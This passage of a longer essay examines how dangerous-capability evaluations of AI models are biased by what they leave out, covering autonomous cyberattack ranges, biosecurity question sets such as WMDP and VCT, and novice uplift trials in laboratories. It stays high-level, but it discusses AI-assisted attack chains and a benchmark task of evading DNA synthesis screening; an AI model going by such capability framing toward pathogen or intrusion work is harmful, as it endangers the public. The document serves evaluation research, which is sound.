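The two also interact, because long tasks tend to need the most tokens. In this invented example, half of all candidate tasks take a person one hour and half take 20 hours, and only the newer model benefits from a higher limit:

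| Model and limit | One-hour tasks | 20-hour tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, either limit | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Newer model, low limit | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Newer model, high limit | 90% | 70% | 80% |

A suite with only the one-hour tasks shows an improvement of 30 points whichever limit the evaluator chooses. The improvement over all tasks is 20 points with the low limit and 45 points with the high limit, so leaving out the long tasks overstates progress in the first case and understates it in the second. An evaluator therefore can't tell the direction of the bias from the task list alone.

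AISI's token limit makes up for its shortage of long tasks, in a sense, by causing failures on 10-hour tasks that might otherwise have appeared only on longer ones, such as 50-hour tasks. But a model that runs out of tokens may have been working slowly towards a solution, whereas one that fails a 50-hour task with plenty of tokens has reached the limit of its ability. If a later model uses tokens more efficiently, AISI's time horizon will rise even if the earlier model could have done the same tasks with more tokens. That would still be a real change for someone worried about attackers with little money.

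### Two simulated networks without defenders

AISI leaves its most realistic tests out of the horizon calculation. These are two simulated networks, or cyber ranges, in which a model starts with a foothold and must carry out a whole attack from there. The attack takes 32 steps in "The Last Ones", a corporate network, and seven in "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system. AISI excludes them because two are too few, which is statistically reasonable, but the horizon is therefore based only on self-contained tasks.

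AISI found that, with a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the best single attempt reached step 22.

An early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the corporate network, but Anthropic's system card reports that it failed on a simulated industrial system, apparently Cooling Tower. In later AISI tests, a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

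Mythos Preview was therefore much less reliable on the networks than on AISI's longest self-contained tasks, which it solved every time, even though its budget on the networks was up to 40 times as large. According to Anthropic's card, an expert would need over 10 hours for what seems to be the corporate network. If that network were typical of 10-hour tasks and *β* were 1, a 60% success rate would imply an 80% horizon of just under four hours. One network is too little evidence to be sure, and a 32-step attack may be unusually demanding for its length. But these results suggest that leaving out the networks makes the estimated horizon longer for the strongest models.

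Neither network has active defenders who watch for suspicious behaviour or disconnect compromised machines, so a model can succeed without avoiding detection. If a defender had a 3% chance of noticing and stopping each of the 32 steps, only 38% of otherwise successful attacks would get through, and Mythos Preview's success rate would fall from 60% to 23%. The real chance of detection could be much higher or lower, depending on the organisation, and a model with information about the defenders might act more cautiously.

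Defenders could also reduce the value of a large token budget. A model with 100 million tokens uses some of them for trial and error, and on a guarded network each failed attempt could set off an alarm. AISI is adding active defences to its future tests, which should show how much larger budgets still help when a network is defended.

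## Biology questions that are safe to publish and have agreed answers

A cyber evaluator can build a practice network and let a model attack it. Nobody can safely do the same with a dangerous virus, so biology evaluators mostly ask questions. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Under the rules for most of these sets, a question must not help an attacker, and experts must agree on its answer.

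### Questions that stop short of the hazard

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of 4,157 four-option questions, 1,520 of them about biology and the rest about cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and consultants worked out how AI might help at each stage of an attack, then wrote questions on topics close to the dangerous knowledge. Some questions cover what a person would have to learn first. Others cover one component of a larger skill, or a neighbouring topic without the sensitive detail.

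At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and any question an expert flagged as sensitive was removed immediately. Two more experts then checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and outside lawyers helped assess whether publication would comply with US export controls, which restrict the release of some technical information.

Li and colleagues removed 122 of their 1,642 biology questions, about 7%, as sensitive. Unusually, they also ran models on the excluded questions. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, did about as well on the sensitive questions as on the published ones, on which they scored 66% and 76% respectively. With 122 questions, each comparison has a margin of error of about eight points, but the excluded share is so small that an eight-point gap would bias the score by only 0.6 points.

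Li and colleagues also tested unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model. After unlearning, Yi-34B's score fell from 76% to 31% on the published questions and to a similar level on the sensitive ones. This suggests the two sets draw on much the same knowledge. But the method also halved the model's score on introductory virology, so it may have removed nearly all of the model's knowledge of the field, which weakens this evidence.

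The 7% covers only questions that somebody wrote. Li and colleagues also left out some areas of biology because they didn't think it was safe even to list them in public. Nobody can count the questions missing from those areas, and the 122 removed questions may not resemble the missing ones.

In April 2024, the developers also removed some biology questions for "insufficient dual-use potential", meaning that the knowledge was of too little use to an attacker, according to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668 questions. The biology section now has 1,273, which is 247 fewer than when it was first published. That drop is about twice the number of questions removed for being sensitive.

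### Why nearby knowledge can mislead

A model can pick the right option without knowing the biology. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% by chance. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers showed three models the options without the questions. All three picked the right answer for the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, leaving 868 that are harder to guess.

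A model that gets those 405 right and guesses the rest would score 49%. By 2025, several models scored 86% on the whole set. If a model with that score also gets all 405 right, it scores 80% on the other 868. Its improvement over guessing is then 55 points on the harder questions but only 37 on the full set. The guessable questions therefore make weak models look more knowledgeable than they are and hide about a third of the improvement.

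Scores on questions about knowledge near a hazard can overstate a model's hazardous skill for other reasons. A model may know a precursor but not the next step, because scientists rarely publish that step or because the developer filtered it out of the training data. Li and colleagues add that a model may have all the facts but be unable to combine them into a working sequence. They also suspect that models have memorized many of the answers, since the question writers drew on open-access papers.

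Scores on these questions can also understate how much a model could help. A model may miss an obscure detail that its user could easily look up, and still give good advice about why an experiment failed. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a test in which each answer is normally found in a single scientific paper. Models did much better when they could search a collection of the papers, which they can't do in WMDP.

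Meta's results also show that models with similar WMDP scores can differ in practical knowledge. Two open models, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, scored 86.4% and 86.3% on WMDP's biology section, but 27% and 41% on text questions about troubleshooting virology experiments.

Another way to keep questions safe is to ask about low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones, as Meta does in some of its private tests. The direction of the resulting bias depends partly on how much scientists have published about each organism. If the low-risk organism is widely studied in laboratories, models will probably do better on questions about it than on questions about the dangerous one. If it is little studied, they may do worse.

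### The Virology Capabilities Test

The troubleshooting questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, developed with the Center for AI Safety. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative than WMDP, whose questions often reminded them of a science quiz. VCT's questions were meant to be practically relevant and to have answers that aren't on the internet. Many of them depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing laboratory work and rarely write down.

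The original set had 322 questions, as *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports. SecureBio's current version, VCT-V2, has 279. Assuming that the 101 text-only questions Meta used come from the original set, the counts are:

| Version | All questions | Text only | Need an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 322 | 101 | 221 |
| VCT-V2 | 279 | 107 | 172 |

The total number of questions fell by 43 while the number of text-only questions grew by six, so the developers must have added some questions or rewritten some to work without an image.

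VCT leaves out questions whose answers are easy to find online, which makes it harder for models because they were trained on much of the internet. Suppose 30% of all practical virology questions have such answers, and a model gets 90% of these right but only 50% of the rest. The model would score 50% on a test without the easy questions, but 62% on the full set. An attacker would ask both kinds of question. The rule still makes sense if the aim is to measure what AI adds to a search engine, because a search engine already answers the easy questions.

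Requiring an agreed answer probably makes a test overstate how useful a model is. Virologists may disagree about why a cell culture died, or the answer may depend on equipment and habits that differ between laboratories. Evaluators can't grade such questions fairly, so they keep only questions with settled answers. Models learn mainly from what people have written, so they are likely to do better where experts agree. If 30% of real problems are unsettled, and a model gives useful advice on 20% of those and 50% of the rest, its score on the test would be 50%, but its rate across all real problems would be 41%.

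Nobody has measured either effect on VCT, so the net direction is unknown. The safety rule adds to the uncertainty, because an evaluator can't publish the excluded questions for others to test.

### How experts can score 22% on questions with agreed answers

Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on VCT, even though each answered only questions in their own specialities. The scoring explains much of this low average, which might otherwise suggest that experts disagree on the answers. Each question has four to ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones.

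Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each correctly 74% of the time. If the judgments are independent, the expert gets all five right 22% of the time (0.74 to the fifth power). OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, which by the same calculation means judging 85% of statements correctly. Requiring all five answers to be right therefore widens the model's lead over the expert from 11 points to 22.

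Guessing is less likely to succeed under this scoring than under WMDP's. Random selection gets a question with four statements right at most about once in 16 tries, and a question with ten statements at most about once in 1,000.

Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the experts still got many statements wrong. Accepting an answer is easier than producing it. A virologist who has never seen a particular problem may recognise the right diagnosis when a colleague explains it. If all questions were equally hard and the rule kept only those that three randomly chosen experts could each answer fully, 1% would remain. Agreeing on the answer key must therefore be less demanding than answering the question fully.

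A low expert score could also come from faulty answer keys. If a question's author was wrong, or was describing one laboratory's habits, good virologists would lose points for sound answers. The models' scores suggest this isn't the main explanation, because the best open models now match the key on more than half of the text-only questions, which would be nearly impossible by luck if the answers were arbitrary. But a sizeable minority of the keys could still be wrong, just as many of the SWE-bench tasks that models still failed turned out to be faulty.

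*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that when SecureBio's experts took these tests, they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. A model that beats their scores has therefore beaten experts working alone for up to half an hour, whereas a virologist with a failed experiment would normally have days to think about it and could ask a colleague.

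### Leaving out the questions with images

Reflection AI tested its open model Beam and 12 other models on VCT-V2, using only the 107 questions that need no image. That excluded 172 of the 279 questions, or 62%. Beam scored 52% on the remaining questions. Its score on the full test could range from 20%, if it failed every image question, to 82%, if it solved them all. Reflection AI warns that its results apply only to the text part of the test.

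A SecureBio project description, apparently for this test, criticizes other evaluations for neglecting the visual side of laboratory help. Reading a gel or judging cells under a microscope is a large part of laboratory work. Dropping the images therefore removes something the developers deliberately added.

Images seem to make little difference to human experts' scores. Experts averaged 22.1% on the full original set, and Reflection AI reports 21.1% for the text-only questions. If both figures applied to the original set, experts would have scored about 23% on the questions with images.

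Images could matter much more for models. In METR's comparison of different kinds of work, models were far weaker at using a computer by sight than at text tasks. *Reasoning4Sciences* reports that an evaluation of 27 models found the key trends on text-only questions, which is somewhat reassuring about the direction of progress, but it doesn't give the size of the gap between text-only questions and those with images. To measure that gap, an evaluator would need to run the same model on both.

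Without such pairs of scores, combining the two sets in one trend line could give a badly wrong growth rate. In 2025, o3 scored 43.8% on the original full set. In Reflection AI's tests, the best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4% on the text-only part of VCT-V2, an apparent gain of 12.6 points. But if o3 did 15 points worse on questions with images than on those without, its text-only score would have been about 54%, and the gain would shrink to about two points. The revision of the questions could also shift the gain in either direction.

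Which score to use also depends on the threat. For a model that can't process images, a low full-test score correctly describes what it can do alone. But a person could describe the photograph and ask the model for a diagnosis. How well that works depends on whether the person knows which features to describe, and a novice may not.

### Scores against experts

SecureBio's other tests include the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), with 100 questions on practical laboratory work with pathogens that worry biosecurity experts, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), with 200 questions on routine methods. Both are entirely text and use the same all-or-nothing scoring. Beam's figures below come from Reflection AI and the other models' from Meta:

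| | VCT, text only | HPCT | MBCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 21–22% | 31% | 33% |
| Code World Model | 23.8% | 31.2% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 25.7% | 33.2% | 38.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.3% | 39.4% | 41.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.7% | 48.1% | 47.4% |
| Beam | 52.0% | 61.0% | 48.5% |

(Beam's VCT score is on the 107 questions from VCT-V2, and the others are on the earlier 101.)

The HPCT column gives an indirect check on VCT's safety rule, because HPCT covers more dangerous pathogens. The models' lead over experts is nearly the same on both tests, whereas it should shrink on HPCT if models were much weaker on more dangerous pathogens. Beam leads the experts by 31 points on VCT and 30 on HPCT, and gpt-oss-120b leads by 19 and 17. Both the models and the experts score higher on HPCT, so its questions are probably just easier. The comparison is only suggestive, because HPCT also tests knowledge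 through questions and each model's score has a margin of error of six to ten points.

All 13 models in Reflection AI's tests beat the expert reference on HPCT, with scores from 48.3% to 61%. Beam came first, GLM-5.2 was 0.3 points behind, and three other models scored 60%. With 100 questions, these differences are too small to rank the five models. Their similar scores could be a coincidence, or the models could all be failing the same questions because some of the answer keys are wrong. Auditing the questions that every strong model misses, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified, would help show which explanation is right.

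Measured improvement depends on the subject as well as the model. Beam is 11 to 13 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b on VCT and HPCT, but only one point ahead on MBCT. The best score in each set of tests rose more evenly, from 41% to 56% on VCT's text-only questions, from 48% to 61% on HPCT, and from 47% to 59% on MBCT, where Kimi K3 now leads. MBCT is probably the cleanest comparison, because its 200 questions appear to be the same in both reports. Reflection AI tested only open models, so closed models may score higher.

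### Experts who answered questions in their own fields

The expert figures for HPCT and MBCT come from people who answered only questions matched to their fields, while the models answered every question. This favours the experts in one respect. Suppose a test covers four fields equally, and each expert scores 31% in their own field and 15% in each of the other three. A single expert would score 19% on the whole test, but the published reference would be 31%, the score of a team that sent each question to the right specialist. A model that scored 25% in every field would score below the team but above any one expert.

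Comparing average scores can mislead in either direction when experts answer different subsets of the questions. If most of the experts came from the field with the easiest questions, their typical score would be higher than if the four fields were equally represented. It is fairer to compare the model with each expert on the questions that expert answered. Zhang, Knight and colleagues report that, by this kind of comparison, o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on VCT, even within their own specialities. This is stronger evidence of an advantage over individual experts than the two averages.

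A human reference score from one question set also can't be used for another. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results on a different set of 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, on which the human average was 40%. All the models in the card beat that average, but comparing their scores with VCT's expert score of 22% would overstate their lead over humans by 18 percentage points.

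The same card shows how much the answer format can matter. OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols and removed the options, so the model had to work out and explain the fix. The median score among 19 scientists with PhDs was 42%, and every model in the card scored lower. The subject differs from virology, so the reversal can't be attributed to the format alone, but a model's lead on multiple-choice questions clearly needn't carry over to questions without listed answers.

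### The case for the rules and the missing hands-on work

The safety rule is easy to defend because public questions about the most dangerous steps could directly help attackers, especially those without expert advice. Removing those questions makes a set safe to publish, so outside researchers can test models and compare results across companies. Ho and Berg point out that question sets are the only biology evaluations that make such comparisons easy, because companies disclose so little about their private tests that outsiders mostly have to trust them.

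An agreed answer key lets a program grade thousands of answers in the same way, which also makes the test cheap to reuse. WMDP cost over $200,000 to develop, or roughly $50 per question, but anyone can now use it for the price of running a model.

The main criticism is that answering questions isn't enough to make a biological weapon, which also takes equipment, materials and the manual skill to carry out delicate procedures. Ho and Berg call this skill, which people learn through physical practice, somatic tacit knowledge. VCT questions can test whether a model can identify what probably went wrong in an experiment, but not whether a person could follow its advice without contaminating the sample. If hands-on work is the real obstacle, even a perfect score would be weak evidence that AI makes an attack more likely to succeed.

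Ho and Berg think this objection is valid but sometimes overstated, since virologists don't seem to rank physical skill far above other obstacles. Li and colleagues make the related argument that knowledge is worth testing even if equipment is the current bottleneck, because laboratory automation and outsourcing may make equipment easier to get, and some kinds of knowledge help people get around the remaining obstacles.

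Because these tests leave out so much, low scores are more informative than high ones. A model that fails questions near the hazard probably can't help much with the hazard itself, but a high score doesn't show that it can. The tests were therefore useful for ruling out danger while models scored below experts. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found that WMDP was largely saturated but VCT was not. A SecureBio researcher says in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that many biology tests are close to saturation and that models often outscore experts. Even open models that anyone can download now beat the expert references on VCT and HPCT, so neither test can still rule out danger from the strongest models.

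## Biology work that cannot be tested on a computer

An evaluator can test whether AI helps people with hands-on biology by putting novices in a laboratory and comparing those who have AI help with those who don't. Researchers call this an uplift trial. Two trials from 2026 seem to conflict. In one, held in a laboratory, access to AI didn't increase the number of novices who finished the main sequence of tasks. In the other, held at computers, it roughly quadrupled novices' odds of answering correctly.

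### Why test suites leave out laboratory steps

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedical research with mathematics and program search, where checking a proposed solution takes very little time or money. Experiments are slow and expensive, and each one gives only part of the answer. If a novice follows a model's advice and the cells die, the advice may have been bad, or the novice may have contaminated the dish. A language model also can't do the lab work itself, so testers have to hire people or set up a robot before the test can start.

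Laboratory steps fail two of the usual inclusion rules because the scaffold can't do physical work and a program can't grade a result until somebody has produced and measured it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends that biosecurity tests be scored by a program where possible and run fast enough to keep up with new models. That is good advice for a test suite, but it excludes nearly all laboratory work.

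Money matters less than one might expect. METR (2026) puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology research. METR sees the shortage of people who can run such trials as the bigger obstacle. This one took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. A benchmark is also easy to reuse, whereas people who have spent eight weeks in a laboratory are no longer novices. (METR replies that models now beat most benchmarks within months, so benchmarks don't stay useful for long either.)

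*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory trials, with eight and ten participants. The first found no evidence that AI helped. The second trial's results leaned in favour of the group with AI, but it was too small to be conclusive.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Everyone first got four hours of training in how to use AI. Then, from June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where staff taught them only safety. The AI group had the latest models from Anthropic, Google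 DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The trial's five tasks together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody could make anything dangerous. They registered the main outcome in advance as finishing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus.

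| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (preliminary) | 77.6% | 81.8% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
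| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

(The completion rates for the first, third, fourth and fifth tasks follow from the published differences and ratios.)

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group finished the core tasks. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Cell culture is the one task where AI probably helped. The difference in success among all assigned participants just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group (P = 0.025). This comparison is weaker evidence because it excludes people based on what they did after the trial began. But the AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner in a comparison that included everyone.

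People with AI also got further on the tasks they didn't finish. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). They added this analysis after the trial because few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

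The low completion rates also made the trial much less sensitive than planned. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (a rise in completion from 6.6% to about 12%), so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both how well novices would do in general and how much AI would help. The size of AI's benefit matters for estimates of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold benefit in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

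### 57 novices at computers

Zhang and colleagues, at Scale AI and SecureBio, gave 57 novices tasks from eight biology-related tests. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds outside science, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI so that each person served as their own comparison. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, to a coding or long-form task and to work with or without AI. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a VCT question to 13 hours for the longest task.

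Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. (Its 95% interval is 2.63 to 6.87.) The accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. AI helped on seven of the eight tests, though by very different amounts:

| Test | Internet only | With AI |
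|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| ABC-Bench, designing DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| ABC-Bench, DNA screening | 0% | 0% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

With AI, novices beat the expert scores on VCT and HPCT, but not on MBCT, where they scored 25.3%. They often scored lower than the models did alone. On LAB-Bench, they scored 42.2%, while the models alone scored 60.5%. Humanity's Last Exam was an exception, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants had found some of its questions in full online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early.

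Long-Form Virology, the test that showed no gain, is a chain of six design problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI didn't help because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, which left little for a model to find. The instructions also omitted a required part of the last problem, so the researchers dropped three of its ten grading criteria for the human participants. Only about 15 people took the test, seven or eight in each group, so it could have detected only a very large effect. Still, help with separate questions may not add up to much over a long project. If so, some of what question tests miss would come from the length of real projects, and they would miss it even in projects done entirely on a computer.

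### Does physical work explain the difference?

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two trials and infers that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. If the trials differed only in the type of work, the difference between their results would measure the bias from leaving physical work out of a test suite.

Differences in the models used can't explain much of the gap between the trials' results, because both groups of AI users had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The laboratory trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected one as large as the computer trial's central estimate. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing the core tasks by that estimate, 4.16, the completion rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%, and 17 or 18 people would have finished instead of four. The laboratory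 trial's interval reaches only to about 17%. It therefore can't exclude a benefit at the bottom of the computer trial's interval, which would imply a completion rate of about 16%.

Other differences are harder to dismiss:

| | Laboratory trial | Computer trial |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Up to 156 hours in total | 1.5 to 13 hours per task |
| Attempts | Unlimited | One final answer |
| What counted as success | Three finished products | Correct answers or working code |
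| Who framed the problem for the AI | The novice | Usually the experts who wrote the question |
| Assignment | Random | Alternating for 10 people, random for 47 |

AI's advantage could shrink simply because novices have more time. A novice with 90 minutes and a search engine has little chance of learning enough virology to answer a VCT question. Over eight weeks, the same person can watch videos, fail, and try again. Both groups in the laboratory study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without AI. A long computer-based project with unlimited attempts might narrow the gap in the same way.

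How the question is framed may matter even more. A participant in the computer trial could paste in a precise question that an expert had written in the right vocabulary. In the laboratory, novices had to work out what to ask, often without knowing what had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't easily spot a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up. People who used AI more didn't do significantly better at cell culture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work.

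The best evidence that manual skill wasn't the only problem comes from the cloning task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, examined the laboratory notebooks and AI conversations and found that many people had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. The original count had made the bench work look like the obstacle, because 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, and only 12 finished.

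| Stage of the cloning task, AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Finished the task | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials but didn't finish, 31 had made a wrong choice at a step that needed no manual skill. The models had often given them bad advice. Among those who chose correctly, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded, about twice the 21% calculated from the original count. That 41% is probably too high for the whole group, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. But at least part of the failure came from work that a computer-based test can cover. Hong and colleagues had even chosen the models partly for their scores on questions about cloning.

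The difference between the trials' results therefore combines the effect of physical work with the effects of time, vague questions and stricter success criteria, and nobody has yet separated them. A developer who saw only the computer results would probably have overestimated how much AI helped novices in the laboratory in mid-2025. But adding physical tasks to the test suite might not have corrected that estimate if an expert had still written the questions.

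The laboratory trial also didn't require participants to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, and the researchers simplified the cloning. This made success easier than it would be for someone working alone. It isn't clear whether AI would help more or less with the missing parts.

### What ABC-Bench adds

ABC-Bench comes closer to practical work, though it still runs entirely on a computer. Liu and colleagues give an AI agent programming tools and three tasks. The agent must design DNA fragments that a laboratory could order and join together, write code for a robot that moves small amounts of liquid, and try to get a DNA order past the checks that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. A program scores all three tasks and gives partial credit.

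The expert scores below come from biologists with a doctorate or similar experience, who had up to five hours per task. The model scores are the average scores of the weakest and strongest of the eight models with usable results.

| Task | Experts | Weakest model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 33% | 70% | 100% |
| DNA screening | 22% | 39% | 78% |
| Programming the robot | 20% | 51% | 100% |

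These scores leave out attempts that a model refused. That is reasonable for measuring ability, but it also selects which attempts count. Claude Opus 4.6 refused more than half of the DNA fragment samples and got a perfect score on the rest, and three of the eight models refused every sample of the screening task. If a model tends to refuse the more worrying samples, and those are also harder, its score is too high.

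ABC-Bench covers some of what question tests miss. The agent has to carry out several steps, use real tools and check its own work, and it can't get points by recognising the right option in a list. But the experts' scores may be too low. Liu and colleagues point out that a biologist would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated program or by hand, whereas the test asked for code. Some experts understood the biology but lost points for programming errors. Requiring answers that a program can score therefore probably widened the models' lead over the experts.

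Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the code, and a person supplied photographs of the robot, told the model where the materials were, and returned any error messages until the code ran. The DNA came out correctly in all three experiments. The model did better than in the simulated version, where it hadn't always checked its code before submitting it, so the computer test understated what it could do with a helper. Three successes are weak evidence, though, because a method that works 37% of the time would succeed in three out of three experiments about 5% of the time.

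The robot replaced little besides the pipetting, and someone still had to prepare the equipment and grow the bacteria that showed whether the DNA was right. Liu and colleagues say their main limitation is that an agent can do nearly all of the benchmark by writing code. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can keep cells alive, work out why an experiment failed, or explain a step to someone who has never done it.

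They also hope that tests of separate steps will eventually show how likely a model is to complete a whole path to harm. The laboratory trial shows why this is hard. Multiplying the internet group's success rates for the three core tasks gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group finished all three, more than five times as many. The tasks were not independent, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and because a person who is good at one task tends to be good at the others.

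### Newer models

Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, which are now well over a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the cloning task, and that they handle badly written questions better. Rodriguez and colleagues expect future trials to find a larger benefit, but they base this prediction on old conversations and new model answers. No published trial of that kind has yet had novices act on the better advice.

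One trial used 2026 models, but without a laboratory. Reflection AI gave a small number of novices five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using only its own model Beam or Kimi K3 for help. It then checked the plans for 14 features that a working plan would need. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The result hardly supports this conclusion, because the sample was small, one participant's score was an outlier, and comparing two models can't show how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection AI says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

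Other recent evidence suggests that practical judgment is still a weakness. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, asked agents what to do next, and graded their answers against criteria based on what the laboratory actually decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge. These scores may be too low as a general estimate, because a different but sensible choice can lose points and the benchmark's developers made tasks harder if a model passed them too easily.

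Question-based tests may also use unusually clean data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* says that existing benchmarks rely on charts and images that researchers selected for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments and ambiguous pictures, so OpenAI built 100 tasks from raw data. Professional scientists seem to notice a similar gap. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT finding that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

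AI models can still help with laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 improved the efficiency of a cloning procedure 79-fold in real experiments. The novices in the laboratory trial also had GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks of the trial. A trial of novices may be a poor guide to what a trained biologist could do with the same model.

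Two interpretations of the laboratory result can both be true. Question tests may overstate practical help to novices, because so much of the work depends on manual skill and on knowing what to ask. This fits the mid-2025 evidence well, however much of the failure was due to manual skill. The trial may also be out of date and understate what current models can do, which is likely for the cloning task, where bad advice was a large part of the problem.

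Better advice could have raised the number of people in the AI group who finished the cloning task from 12 to roughly 25 of 77, assuming that all 60 who requested materials had made the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded. But only 14 people in that group produced the virus, a task for which the researchers supplied the DNA, so perfect advice on cloning alone could have raised completion of the core tasks from 5% to at most 18%, unless it also left people more time for the other tasks. Raising it further would require newer models to help novices with virus production too, and no published trial has tested whether they can.

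## Ways to estimate and report what was left out

Measuring what biology questions miss takes a laboratory and months of work. Doing the same for coding tasks can cost less than $100, because many excluded tasks still run and an evaluator can try a model on them. Evaluators rarely do this, and some excluded tasks won't run, but in either case simple arithmetic can still bound the error in the score.

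### Running the excluded tasks

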